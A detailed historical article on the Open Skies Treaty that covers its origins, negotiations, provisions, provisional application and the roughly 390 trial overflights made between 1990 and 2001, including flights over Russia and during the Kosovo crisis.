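# Open Skies trial overflights before the treaty's entry into force in 2002

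## What was the Open Skies Treaty?

The Treaty on Open Skies allows member states to fly unarmed aircraft, fitted with cameras and other agreed sensors, over one another's territory. Twenty-five states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, all of them NATO members, former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or former Soviet republics. Its negotiators wanted to build confidence between former opponents and help them check that others kept to separate arms control agreements. The treaty itself does not limit tanks, troops or missiles. It took effect only on 1 January 2002. Until then, the signatories made trial observation flights by voluntary agreement, following most of the treaty's rules. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) count nearly 400 such flights in *Open Skies*, a history for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

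### The proposals of 1955 and 1989

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea in Geneva on 21 July 1955, at a summit of American, Soviet, British and French leaders. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and photograph each other's territory from the air, so that neither need fear a surprise attack. That evening, the reaction of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, was "100 percent negative", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). He thought overflights would do nothing for disarmament and would only confirm the fragments of information that the two intelligence services already held. Two weeks later the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, added that both countries were large enough to hide anything, and that the plan left out forces stationed abroad,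 of which the Americans had many.

Khrushchev had a point, because the Soviet Union was a closed society and the Americans stood to learn far more from the exchange than they gave away. Dunay and colleagues think it plausible that Eisenhower made the offer expecting a refusal, though they also cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who judged Eisenhower's fear of surprise attack to be genuine. Eisenhower had already approved another means of surveillance, the U-2 spy plane. According to *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a history for the US Defense Department, American U-2s crossed the Soviet Union without permission two dozen times from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Reconnaissance satellites then replaced the U-2 flights, which the Russian military remembered for decades.

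The Soviet position softened under Mikhail Gorbachev. At a conference in Stockholm in 1986, his negotiators accepted aerial inspection of military exercises for the first time, though the two sides still had to agree on whose aircraft to use. Until then, the Soviets had argued that a foreign inspection plane might carry hidden intelligence equipment, and the same argument came up again in the Open Skies talks.

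The 1989 revival of Open Skies was partly a Canadian idea. John Noble, who ran the Canadian foreign ministry's arms control bureau, describes in Noble (2020), *Canada's Role in German Unification*, how his staff developed a plan that Prime Minister Brian Mulroney pressed on President George H. W. Bush in early May. Mulroney warned that Gorbachev might make the proposal first. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, thought it "smacked of gimmickry", but Bush liked it because a Soviet leader committed to openness would find it hard to refuse in public. He announced it in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. American officials had first considered an arrangement between the two superpowers, but in the speech Bush invited the allies on both sides to take part.

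Satellites could by then photograph much of what an aircraft could, but the smaller states still wanted the flights. Only the superpowers had extensive satellite coverage, and other states had to accept being photographed. Aircraft could also fly beneath cloud, and their arrival was harder to predict than a satellite's orbit. The treaty promised Canada and most of Europe a way to check for themselves, without depending on what Washington chose to share.

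### Ottawa, Budapest and Vienna

NATO agreed on its opening position in December 1989. Member governments proposed to open their whole territories to overflights, limited only by flight safety and international law. The observing state would use its own aircraft and could carry almost any sensor except signal-interception equipment. Despite this common position, American officials still thought in terms of one bloc watching the other. The French, whom events soon proved right, wanted a treaty among individual states because they thought some Warsaw Pact members might be keener to fly over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe.

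Foreign ministers opened the talks in Ottawa on 12 February 1990, three months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and spent much of their time on German unification. The Soviet delegation wanted to close some areas for national security reasons, allow only modest sensors, use the host country's aircraft, and share all images among all parties. Its Warsaw Pact allies distanced themselves from these positions in open session. At a second round in Budapest, from 23 April to 10 May 1990, the Soviet delegation accepted radar in principle, but the parties did not agree on how sharp any of the images should be.

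The talks then stopped for a year and a half while diplomats dealt with German unification, the Gulf War and negotiations on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The CFE treaty also gave them a reason to resume. Before it was signed in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved some 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces out of the area it covered, beyond the reach of its inspectors. An Open Skies treaty would also cover Siberia.

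Dunay and colleagues attribute the breakthrough mainly to the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. When the delegations met in Vienna that September, the Soviet team had no new instructions but acted as if new ones were coming. Full rounds followed there in November 1991 and January 1992. Between those two rounds the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its seat, and Ukraine and Belarus joined in their own right.

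### What the signatories agreed

An observing state may plan a route over any point of the observed state's territory. The observed state may not refuse a route on national security grounds, even over the White House or a missile base. If a route crosses airspace that is dangerous to aircraft, the observed state must name the hazard and either suspend the activity that causes it or propose another altitude, route or time. Under the text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), such a change may not prevent observation of any place. The only area always excluded is a ten-kilometre-wide strip along the border with any country outside the treaty.

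Each state has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may make over other states, which cannot exceed its passive quota. According to *Open Skies* (2012), an overview from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, states set the quotas based on a country's area, population and military, strategic and economic weight. The United States accepted 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus, which count as one, accepted 42 between them. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and Ukraine accepted 12 each, Norway 7 and Portugal 2. All were subject to a cap of three quarters in the opening years. Active quotas were difficult to allocate because almost every state wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. The first distribution allowed 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, eight of them by the United States, and gave Russia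 and Belarus four over the United States. Flights made under these quotas are called quota flights, as opposed to trial flights.

The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival but does not disclose the route until its team has landed. The team hands over a mission plan at least 24 hours before take-off, and the flight must end within 96 hours of its arrival. Dunay and colleagues concede that a host can hide a good deal of movable equipment in a day, though it cannot prepare weeks ahead for a particular route.

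The observing and host states fly together. When the observing state brings the aircraft, the host may send two flight monitors and an interpreter, plus one more monitor for each sensor station operated by the crew. Covers that can be removed only from outside the aircraft block the sensors on the way in and out. The crew may not transmit images from the air, so at least a day passes before anyone can use them, which is too late to aim an attack at a moving target. Afterwards both sides sign a report that goes to every member state, and any member may ask for copies of the images.

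Whose aircraft to use was among the hardest questions. The Soviet military feared that foreign planes would carry hidden sensors, so it wanted a "taxi option" that would let the observed state insist on using its own aircraft for flights over its territory. The Americans thought the observing state should be free to use its own plane. They attached a condition to the taxi option, probably because they worried that a host would offer a plane with poor cameras. A host that chose the option had to supply an aircraft with every permitted sensor, working at the full sharpness the treaty allows. Dunay and colleagues trace the deal to a 1990 meeting at Irkutsk between the foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, where the Soviet side gave up its closed areas in return for the taxi option. Clear and Block date the concessions later, with the Americans agreeing in part in November 1991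 and in full only in January 1992. Perhaps the ministers settled the principle and left their delegations to argue over it for another year.

Signatories may fit four types of sensor, all of a kind that any member can buy on the open market:

| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | Uses and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Panoramic and framing cameras | 30 centimetres | The main instrument; needs daylight and a clear view |
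| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Live picture on board |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat images by day or night, though not through cloud; only by mutual agreement until 2006 |
| Synthetic-aperture radar | 3 metres | Works in darkness and through cloud; shows buildings, airports and ships, and misses single vehicles |

Ground resolution measures the smallest detail an image can show, so a lower figure means a sharper picture. The negotiators adopted the Soviet figure of 30 centimetres for cameras after a long argument. In Budapest, the NATO states had insisted on 15 centimetres or better, and the Soviet delegation and the East Europeans on nothing finer than 30. The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate, but in 1992 the signatories adopted another measure for cameras, the width of the narrowest bar that can be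 distinguished on a striped test target. A camera rated at 30 centimetres by that measure has a resolution of roughly 60 centimetres under the treaty's definition, which surprised many observers at the time.

The permitted images still let an analyst tell a tank from a truck, and a truck from a car, and therefore count the vehicles in a depot or notice that a division has left its barracks. They don't show the details of how a particular tank is built. This was a compromise that let the observer recognise major weapons and a gathering army while the host kept its technical secrets. The radar limit favours the host even more. The Soviet delegation first offered a resolution of 10 metres, and even the treaty's 3 metres is too coarse to pick out a vehicle reliably, so a column moving under cloud or at night could well escape notice.

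The signatories left many questions, including how to measure resolution, to the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), a body in Vienna where every member has a seat. The commission settles disputes, distributes the active quotas each year and can approve better sensors without a formal amendment. It decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so a single government can block a decision, as Turkey did when Cyprus applied to join.

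### The condition for entry into force

A state must ratify a treaty, usually through a vote in parliament, before all of it becomes binding on that state. The Open Skies Treaty was to take effect 60 days after 20 states had deposited their ratifications. Those 20 had to include Canada and Hungary, which keep the treaty documents as its depositaries, and every state with a passive quota of eight or more.

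The quota rule delayed the treaty's entry into force. The requirement for 20 ratifications did not, since 22 states had ratified by the middle of 1995. Besides Hungary, the rule required ratification by ten states: Belarus, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. (Belarus is arguable, as it had no quota apart from Russia's.) Norway, with a quota of seven flights, was just below the threshold. The rule made sense, because few governments would have opened their skies under a treaty that left out Russia or the United States. But it let each of the required states keep all the others waiting, and Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did so for years. Nobody seems to have expected this in 1990. Entry into force was one of the few topics on which the experts in Ottawa made any progress, and Dunay and colleagues class it among the "fairly simple issues".

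Talks on the Open Skies Treaty opened in Ottawa in February 1990, and the treaty was signed in Helsinki in March 1992. In November 2001, Russia and Belarus deposited the last ratifications needed, and the treaty entered into force in January 2002. The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

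## What rules applied before the treaty was in force?

The treaty did not bind its signatories for almost ten years after they signed it. In the meantime they applied a small part of it, chiefly the articles that set up the OSCC. The trial flights were separate from this, and each one depended on an agreement between the states that took part, because no article obliged a state to accept one. The crews still followed most of the treaty's rules, and the commission learned from their results.

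### Which articles applied provisionally

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it usually owes the others very little. Negotiators can agree, though, that the signatories will carry out chosen parts of the text before the whole of it is in force, which lawyers call provisional application. Article XVIII of the Open Skies Treaty names six such parts. In the text from the Government of Canada they are:

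| Provision | What it required of signatories |
|---|---|
| Article VI, Section I, paragraph 4 | Within 90 days of signature, give the others a standing diplomatic clearance number for Open Skies flights and name the languages for flights over one's territory |
| Article X, paragraphs 1 to 3, 6 and 7 | Set up the OSCC, decide there by consensus, let any state put any treaty issue on the agenda, and ask for offices in Vienna |
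| Article XI | Send notifications and reports in writing, through official channels |
| Article XIII, Section I, paragraphs 1 and 2 | On ratifying, hand over a list of up to 400 people who will carry out flights; other states have 30 days to reject a name |
| Article XIV | Treat Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one party |
| Annex L, Section I | Follow the OSCC's rules on sessions, chairmanship, languages and confidentiality |

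The rules in the table cover a committee and its correspondence, and none of them lets one state fly over another. The articles on quotas, sensors, routes, refusals and images did not apply until the treaty entered into force.

Even the commission had only some of its later powers. Any signatory could raise a complaint there, but the negotiators held back the paragraphs under which members examine compliance, decide on new applicants and approve better sensors. Only some of the rules on personnel applied. States that ratified exchanged names, but the paragraph on visas and the section on diplomatic immunity were not yet in effect, so the host decided the status of a crew that landed for a trial flight in 1995.

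The selection makes more sense given how much the negotiators had left open. Under the treaty, the commission had to finish several tasks during provisional application: divide flight costs, design notification forms, agree on a tape format for exchanging data, decide who develops the film, and set how often a crew must mark its images with height and position. If the commission had started work only when the treaty took effect, the first quota flights would have had to wait for these rules.

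Article XVIII also phases in certain duties between 2002 and the end of 2005, such as the requirement for a full set of sensors on a taxi aircraft. This phase-in applies to states already bound by the treaty, not to the earlier trial flights.

### How long provisional application lasted

The treaty's provisional application first ran for 12 months from the day the treaty opened for signature, until March 1993. Extending it required the agreement of all the signatories, and it would end in any case when the treaty took effect. The member states could then prolong it for a signatory that had still not ratified, which by 2002 meant only Kyrgyzstan, a late signatory in December 1992. Any signatory, including those that had not ratified, could therefore have ended the commission's mandate by refusing an extension, but none seems to have done so.

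The extensions are poorly documented. Dunay and colleagues list the titles of the commission's decisions, and only the title of Decision 24, of 24 December 1997, mentions an extension. There must have been at least one earlier extension, since the first period had run out more than four years before. A decision of 25 June 2001 on the commission's "working modalities" may well have included the last extension, because the title of Decision 24 uses the same phrase.

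Sources also disagree on when provisional application began. The Government of Canada's treaty register gives 22 October 1993. *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim* (2002), a notice in the Dutch government's treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad, gives 24 March 1992, the day of signing. The Dutch date must be right for the start, because the 12 months in Article XVIII run from that day. The commission was also meeting within two weeks of signing and had adopted at least nine decisions by the Canadian date.

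Canada's date of 22 October 1993 probably marks some later step. The signatories needed an extension that year, and this may be the day they agreed on one or the day it took effect. If so, the commission may have worked for seven months without formal authority, including in July, when it adopted two decisions. This is a guess, because the register has no note explaining the date.

### The commission's work, 1992 to 2001

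The OSCC first met on 2 April 1992, nine days after the signing, although its rules allowed 60 days. Under Annex L of the treaty, it holds at least four sessions a year of up to four weeks each, in six languages, and the states take turns as chair in French alphabetical order. Its proceedings are confidential unless the members agree otherwise, which is one reason outsiders know much more about its decisions than about the arguments behind them.

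Four working groups prepared the decisions. They dealt with costs, with sensors and their calibration, with the procedures and forms for notifications, and with flight rules. Dunay and colleagues count 24 decisions between 1992 and 2000. By their own list the total should be 23, because Decision 23 never appeared, and the last of the numbered series dates from December 1997. Most of the work came early:

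| Year | Numbered decisions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 7 | Costs, camera heights, film processing, radar resolution |
| 1993 | 5 | Marking of images, the commission's own expenses, calibration targets |
| 1994 | 6 | Video and infrared sensors, data formats, storage and sharing of data |
| 1995 | 3 | Mission plans, aircraft call signs, a central data bank |
| 1996 | 1 | A standard form for pre-flight inspections |
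| 1997 | 1 | Extension of provisional application |

Some of these decisions cover small details. The treaty required the commission to settle the costs by 30 June 1992, and it did so on 29 June, though it adopted the final text only in December. That text, printed in Tractatenblad, lets a host charge each visitor no more than 75 ecus a day for meals and lodging (the ecu was the European accounting unit before the euro). The host must sell them fuel at the lowest commercial price at Cologne airport. Another decision of 29 June does little more than add a volt-ohm meter to the tools that the host's inspectors may carry on board. These tools helped address the Soviet fear of hidden equipment.

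On the same day, the commission adopted its method for working out how low each camera may fly, which became the basis of all later checks on cameras. Trial flights then helped it develop a method for measuring radar resolution. In October and November 1992, aircraft from Denmark, Russia and Canada tested three quite different radars over special targets in Hungary, and the commission adopted the method on 10 December. The working groups later collected the technical detail in a Sensor Guidance Document, which explains several of the decisions more fully for the people who certify aircraft. The commission also held two seminars, in December 1992 and July 1994, on using the flights to monitor the environment.

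The decisions that Dunay and colleagues call legally binding were binding only from 2002. In Tractatenblad, the first three each end with a clause that brings them into force together with the treaty. A crew that calculated its camera's height differently in 1996 would have broken no obligation, though it would have had difficulty persuading its hosts to accept the method.

The commission's work slowed in 1995 because the missing ratifications left it with less reason to hurry, but it continued to work on guidance for certification. From 1996 the Russian delegation was more accommodating, and the commission agreed on a simpler certification procedure, in which a state submits the minimum heights it has already measured for its cameras and the other states confirm them. Dunay and colleagues credit this change with making the certifications of 2002 much easier. The working groups stopped meeting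 after 1997, having settled many questions but not all.

The commission became active again after the Russian parliament approved the treaty in April 2001. It issued a decision on working modalities in June and one on informal working groups at the end of October. On 17 December, two weeks before the treaty entered into force, it adopted new rules of procedure and the provisions for the first round of certifications.

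In 1999, when the working groups were idle, states still flew 64 trial missions, 39 per cent of the number that the treaty's initial quotas would have allowed.

### Flights by invitation

A state controls its own airspace and may admit any foreign aircraft, so the trial flights did not need a treaty. Finland, for example, exchanged test flights with Germany in 1997, although it had not signed the treaty and so could not have applied any of it provisionally. The OSCC did not authorise or allocate such flights because the articles on quotas were not in force.

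One paragraph of Annex L allows something very like a trial flight. Two member states may agree to fly over each other outside the quotas while following the treaty's procedures. But this paragraph is in Section III of the annex, and the signatories provisionally applied only Section I. It also makes the images available to the OSCC unless the two states agree otherwise, and the trial partners didn't make theirs available.

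Before the treaty was in force, crews on trial overflights voluntarily followed most of its rules. Dunay and colleagues name two important exceptions: the handling of images and the closure of some airspace.

Only the states that took part in a trial received its images, and other signatories had no right to copies. Dunay and colleagues attribute this restriction to the trials being voluntary. This is plausible, because a government that had invited one foreign crew had not agreed to show its airfields to some two dozen other states.

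The hosts also kept some airspace closed, for what Dunay and colleagues call "various reasons", although the treaty does not let hosts close any area. The Soviet delegation had asked for closed areas in 1990. *The Open Skies Treaty*, a September 2000 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, says the delegation also wanted a limit on the length of flights and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet over nuclear power plants, cities and similar places. Any host could make such demands again in a trial.

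### What a host could refuse

With the treaty in force, a host may prohibit a flight within its passive quota only if the flight breaks the treaty's rules or the visiting team arrives more than 24 hours late. It must write the reason into the mission plan at once and send every member state a written explanation within seven days. A prohibited flight does not count against the visitor's quota. A host may ask for changes to the route because of dangerous weather, an unusable airfield, or a plan that breaks the treaty's planning rules. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the visitors submit their plan, the visitors may cancel the flight without it counting against their quota.

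The treaty's overflight rules did not apply to trials. A host country could refuse a flight, accept a German crew but not an American one, exclude a region or a sensor, or postpone the visit until an exercise was over, and it did not have to give a reason.

Voluntary flights were also a weak test of short notice, because the host had already agreed to the visit and could have prepared for it well before the formal notice arrived. Trial partners could still rehearse the treaty's 72 hours' notice and its late disclosure of the route, and presumably many did.

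The host state had agreed to each trial flight, which limits what the trials can show. Dunay and colleagues judge them a success, write that they proved "the functionality of the equipment and of the Treaty provisions", and describe the trial period as a "quasi-implementation". This is fair for cameras, inspections, film processing and the work of mixed crews, which can be tested as well with a consenting host as with a reluctant one. It does not hold for the provisions that compel a state to accept a flight, because a flight the host agreed to cannot show what the same host would do with one it did not want, the case that matters most under the treaty.

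The count of nearly 400 flights includes only those that both sides agreed to. Since no rule required a state to report a refusal, there is no way to tell how many requests were refused, or whether refusals were more common for particular countries or sites.

Still, Russia let trial flights pass over its intercontinental missile silos, which is more than a sceptic in 1992 would have expected of a military that still resented the U-2 spy flights. This was evidence of goodwill, which a government could withdraw without breaking any rule. Member states became obliged to accept observation flights on 1 August 2002, when the quota flights began.

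## Who flew over whom between 1990 and 2001?

The first trial flight took place on 6 January 1990, two years before the treaty was signed. A Canadian C-130 Hercules transport plane took off from Ferihegy airport near Budapest at 9:16 in the morning and spent three hours flying a large, lopsided figure eight over Hungary, at heights between 1,500 and 4,900 metres. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off*, the plane carried neither cameras nor surveillance radar. "We saw what we could out of the aircraft window," a Canadian diplomat said.

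Canada and Hungary had devised the flight to prepare for the Ottawa conference, which opened five weeks later. Hungary still belonged to the Warsaw Pact, and Winkler, Krasznai and Banner report in *Aerial Photography, Photogrammetry and Microwave Remote sensing Instruments in the Verification Activities* that the route passed over Soviet as well as Hungarian military facilities. The visit lasted from 4 to 7 January, according to the Hungarian Government's *The anniversary of the signing and entering into force of the Treaty*. The 15 Canadians, including the aircrew, came in a military plane from their base at Lahr in West Germany, with permission to cross Czechoslovakia, another Warsaw Pact country.

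The two governments wanted to rehearse the paperwork and the flying procedures. According to Stars and Stripes' *Canadian military plane making open skies test flight in Hungary* (1990), they followed the rules they expected in a future agreement, except that the plane had no sensors and they gave themselves ample time to coordinate. NATO was then proposing that a visiting team give no more than 16 hours' notice. The Christian Science Monitor's article describes the test as a complete success that showed states could set up such flights "safely and fast". The flight was good evidence of safety but weak evidence of speed, given the extra time to coordinate. It also did not address the questions that divided the delegations in Ottawa, because a plane without sensors produces no images.

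The Hungarians flew over Canada on 16 January 1992, this time with cameras and radar. Spencer (1990), in *Opening the Sky*, had expected the flight within weeks, but the two governments had agreed to wait for significant progress in the talks, which then stalled.

### The course of a trial mission

After the signing, a trial mission usually lasted about five days and could include more than one flight. Clear and Block describe how the Americans ran theirs. The Russian visit to the United States from 28 July to 4 August 1997, the first by a Russian Open Skies aircraft, is a good example of the steps.

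Planning for such a visit began months ahead. The On-Site Inspection Agency, the US Defense Department body that then carried out arms control inspections, would send a team chief and two colleagues to the partner country to settle the dates. They also agreed on who would pay for hotel rooms, how the visitors would buy jet fuel, who would service the aircraft, and how to handle visas and customs. When Americans were the observers, their planning team chose the route and the areas to photograph about four weeks before the mission, with alternatives for bad weather. It isn't clear whether the hosts learned the route then or only after the team had landed, as the treaty requires.

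Under the treaty, the observing state gives formal notice in a standard message called a Format 12, which includes its arrival time and the names of its team. The host has 24 hours to reply with a Format 13. On American trial missions, the Format 12 went out well before the 72-hour deadline because everyone already knew what it would contain.

The Russians landed at Dulles airport near Washington in an An-30, a Soviet-built survey plane with two propeller engines. At the point of entry, the hosts brief a visiting team on weather, hazards and local rules. American inspectors spend up to eight hours checking that a foreign aircraft and its sensors match what other states have certified, and must finish at least four hours before take-off. The visitors may first examine the inspectors' tools, as a Ukrainian team did in Georgia in April 1997.

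The visitors hand over their mission plan, and the host has four hours to accept it or propose changes. Either side may also request a demonstration flight, in which the crew flies an oval circuit over a test target with the cameras running. This adds a day to the 96 hours the treaty allows. A Bulgarian crew made such a flight over Dayton, Ohio, in July 1998.

At least four American officials usually flew aboard a foreign plane over the United States. The deputy team chief, always a pilot or navigator, explained American air traffic controllers' instructions to the foreign crew. The linguists had to speak Russian well, and they could discuss the equipment in detail because they also operated the sensors on American flights. The two sides watched each other handle the film. When a British operator changed a roll over Scotland in 1996, an American observer initialled a record to confirm that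 he had seen it.

On 1 August 1997 the Russians photographed the naval station at Mayport, in Jacksonville, Florida. Long flights have to be planned around the maximum distance the treaty sets for each airfield, which is 660 kilometres in Bulgaria and up to 6,500 in Russia. A mission over a large country can therefore take several days, with stops at agreed refuelling airfields. In April 2014, on a mission under the treaty, a joint team had three flying days in Russia and could observe 5,500 kilometres, according to honvedelem.hu's *Hungarian–Canadian Observation Flight in Russia* (2014). It covered 1,397 kilometres on the first day, in just under four hours.

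Weather often determined what images a mission could collect. The early trials showed that aircraft had less advantage over satellites in cloudy weather than expected. Because their cameras were not allowed to show detail finer than 30 centimetres, crews found they could not fly below about 800 to 1,000 metres. When the cloud was lower than that, they had to wait, using their spare days.

After landing, the two sides could develop the film in the host country, which in the United States meant at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio. Or the visitors could take it home with two people from the host state, who watched the processing and returned with a copy. The two sides ended the mission with a joint report. The An-30 probably flew straight on to Canada, since the Russians made a trial flight there on 6 August.

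The United States took part in 24 trial missions between 1994 and 1997 and spent about $7 million a year on Open Skies, which comes to a little over $1 million per mission. That overstates the cost of a mission, because the budget also covered training, airfields and film processing. The Air Force paid about $2,500 for each hour its OC-135B observation plane flew.

### How many missions there were

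Dunay and colleagues give two figures for the trial flights, "some 350" and "nearly 400". The first covers missions among signatories from 1992 to the end of 2001, and their list has 348 of them. The second adds 42 missions with states that had not signed, such as Finland and Sweden, which they list separately. Together that makes 390. By year, the two lists break down as follows:

| Year | Missions among signatories | Of these, with Russia | Missions with non-signatories |
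|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1993 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 1994 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 1995 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 1996 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| 1997 | 42 | 13 | 5 |
| 1998 | 54 | 11 | 3 |
| 1999 | 64 | 13 | 9 |
| 2000 | 56 | 12 | 10 |
| 2001 | 59 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 348 | 72 | 42 |

The figure of 39 per cent of the initial quotas for 1999 rightly excludes the nine missions with non-signatories, because those states had no quotas.

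Some entries are not flights by one state over another. They include the 1992 radar tests in Hungary, two large multinational exercises for certifying aircraft, and several missions on which Germans collected reference images in Spain and Bulgaria. One of the 42 entries with non-signatories is a ground display in Chile, where the Americans took an OC-135B in March 2000.

Dunay and colleagues' list omits some real missions, however. Clear and Block list 34 American trial missions up to October 1998, and five of these are missing from it: visits to Canada and Ukraine in 1994, to Britain in 1996 and to Slovakia in 1997, and a German visit to the United States in June 1995. The last omission is odd, because the German plane was the first foreign aircraft to fly over the United States on a trial mission. Dunay and colleagues also include a German visit to the United States in December 1993 that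 the Americans did not record. They took their totals from the German armed forces' verification centre and from yearbooks of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so gaps in the record of other countries' flights are not surprising. A complete count would probably be a little over 390 missions. The number of flights would be higher, since a single mission could include several. The Americans, for example, flew twice on their first trial mission, over Hungary in July 1993.

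Well over two thirds of the missions among signatories paired a NATO country with a former Warsaw Pact or Soviet state. The rest paired countries within one of these groups and were more common in the early years. In 1994, for example, crews from the Western European Union, a defence grouping of NATO's European members, practised over one another's countries, and Slovakia and Ukraine flew over each other. Hungary and Romania, which also had their own bilateral agreement, exchanged flights almost every year from 1997.

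Germany took part in 38 per cent of the missions among signatories. Excluding about twenty missions on which Germans were only guests of two other states, its share was a little under a third, still large for one country among 27. Dunay and colleagues count Iceland and Kyrgyzstan as the only signatories that never took part, although Kyrgyz observers joined a German flight over Ukraine in September 2001.

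### Flights over Russia

The first mission after the signing took place on 2 April 1992, the day the OSCC first met, when a crew from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg flew over Poland in a C-130. The Poles flew over the three countries five days later, also in a C-130. British observers flew over Russia and Belarus from 2 to 7 September 1992 in an Andover, a small twin-engined transport. This was the first trial flight over Russia, months after the end of the Soviet Union.

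Few others followed for several years. The Germans and the Russians exchanged visits in the summer of 1993, and the Russians flew over Britain that June. From 9 to 17 October 1995 the Germans flew their own Tupolev Tu-154M jet airliner across Siberia, where CFE inspectors could not go. On other missions German observers saw the sites beyond the Urals where Russia was destroying weapons and, from Ukraine, the Black Sea fleet. No other arms control treaty covered these sites or the fleet. Dunay and colleagues consider these flights the most valuable of the trial period for arms control.

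They also date Russia's greater involvement from 1996, but their list shows no missions with Russia that year and 13 in 1997. Russia took part in eight missions in the five years to the end of 1996 and in 64 over the next five. Over the whole period, other states flew 36 missions over Russia, and Russia flew 34 over them.

Very few of the trial flights were between the United States and Russia. Each visited the other twice, in the summer of 1997 and again in 2000, while Germany and Russia visited each other 20 times. The Russians flew over the United States in July and August 1997, and the Americans went to Russia two weeks later. In July 2000 the Russians flew from Washington to Alaska and along the Aleutian Islands with German observers aboard, and the Americans flew over Russia in September. These were four missions in ten years, whereas the Americans alone could make eight flights over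 Russia and Belarus in the treaty's first year. The Congressional Research Service counts only one other American flight in that first year, over Ukraine and jointly with Canada, so Russia was by far the Americans' main interest.

It is unclear why the United States and Russia made so few trial flights together. Distance and cost must have played a part, since American crews had much farther to travel than German crews, who can reach Moscow in an afternoon. The United States also had excellent satellites, so it needed the pictures less. It still made 34 trial flights up to October 1998, including five with Ukraine.

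Even after 1997, Russia accepted far fewer flights than the treaty would have required. Other signatories flew seven missions over its territory in 1999 and eight in 2001, roughly a quarter of the treaty's initial quota of 31 a year for Russia and Belarus combined. The signatories together reached 39 per cent of their quotas in 1999. The Russian government could therefore appear cooperative while accepting few flights and choosing which countries made them.

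### Whose aircraft they used

During the trials no host could insist on supplying the aircraft (the taxi option), yet visitors to Russia increasingly flew in what were probably Russian planes. At least seven of the 36 missions over Russia used the visitors' own aircraft: two British, two German, and one each by Norway, France and Canada. All seven took place by 1999. In 2000 and 2001 every mission over Russia used an An-30 or a Tu-154M, both types that Russia flew. The Czechs had An-30s of their own and may have brought one, but the British, the Norwegians and the French had all come in their own planes on earlier missions.

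The list gives only the type of aircraft, not its owner or the reason for the choice, so this does not prove that the Russian military insisted. Borrowing the host's plane also saves a small team a long ferry flight. Still, the outcome was what the Soviet delegation had asked for in 1990.

Sources disagree about which aircraft the Americans flew over Russia in August 1997. Dunay and colleagues list an OC-135B, and Clear and Block list an An-30. Clear and Block are probably right, because they wrote for the agency that ran the mission and give the tail number of every OC-135B used on the other missions. The Americans flew over Russia again in September 2000, in a Russian type, the Tu-154M. If Clear and Block are right about 1997, the OC-135B, which the United States had converted for Open Skies, never made a trial flight over Russia, the country it was mainly meant to observe.

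Other hosts also lent their planes to visiting teams. Foreign teams flew 11 trial missions over the United States up to October 1998, six of them in the American OC-135B. A Ukrainian team was the first, in August 1994. Ukraine returned in April 1997 with its own An-30, which Clear and Block call the first military aircraft from the former Warsaw Pact to fly over the United States.

Germany had to borrow aircraft after losing its own Open Skies plane, a Tu-154M that had once carried the East German head of state. In September 1997, three months after other states had checked it in a trial certification, the plane collided with an American C-141 military transport over the South Atlantic, killing everyone aboard both planes. No trial mission took place in that region, so the Tu-154M was probably on other duty. Germany had planned to fit it with radar and an infrared scanner in 1998.

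The loss of its only observation aircraft hardly affected the number of missions for Germany, the busiest participant, because its partners were willing to share theirs. Within a month Germans were flying over Romania in an An-30. In 1998 they flew over Hungary in an An-26, the type the Hungarians used, and over Poland in an American OC-135B that had visited Germany the week before. Germany took part in 14 missions in 1997, 17 in 1998 and 20 in 1999, though Germans were only guests on several of the 1999 missions.

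### The Kosovo crisis

From 7 to 11 June 1999, Russian observers flew over American bases in Germany while the United States was assembling its task force for Kosovo. NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia since March, with Germany taking part, and Russia strongly opposed the war. The flight was one of several ways Russia watched the build-up. In May, Russians had inspected forces in Macedonia and Albania under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on exchanging military information, and the American air base at Aviano in Italy under the CFE treaty.

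Dunay and colleagues conclude that the combination showed the value of these agreements under crisis conditions. That conclusion needs qualifying for Open Skies, because Germany could have refused the flight without explanation, whereas the inspections in Macedonia, Albania and Italy took place under agreements already in operation. The episode does show that a government at war was prepared to let a critical outsider photograph its ally's bases without any treaty obligation to do so. It probably helped that the outsider was seeing preparations that NATO was happy to advertise.

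Russia also kept its own airspace open to NATO members during the bombing. Observers from Poland, which had joined the alliance that March, flew over Russia from 17 to 21 May with Germans aboard. The Russians flew over Norway at the end of April and over Poland in late June. Russia took part in 13 trial missions in 1999, two more than the year before. None was with the United States, but none had been in 1998 either.

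Russia allowed flights over its missile silos. These flights were practice for one of the most sensitive cases the treaty would bring. Dunay and colleagues do not date them or name the visitors.

### Flights outside the treaty's membership

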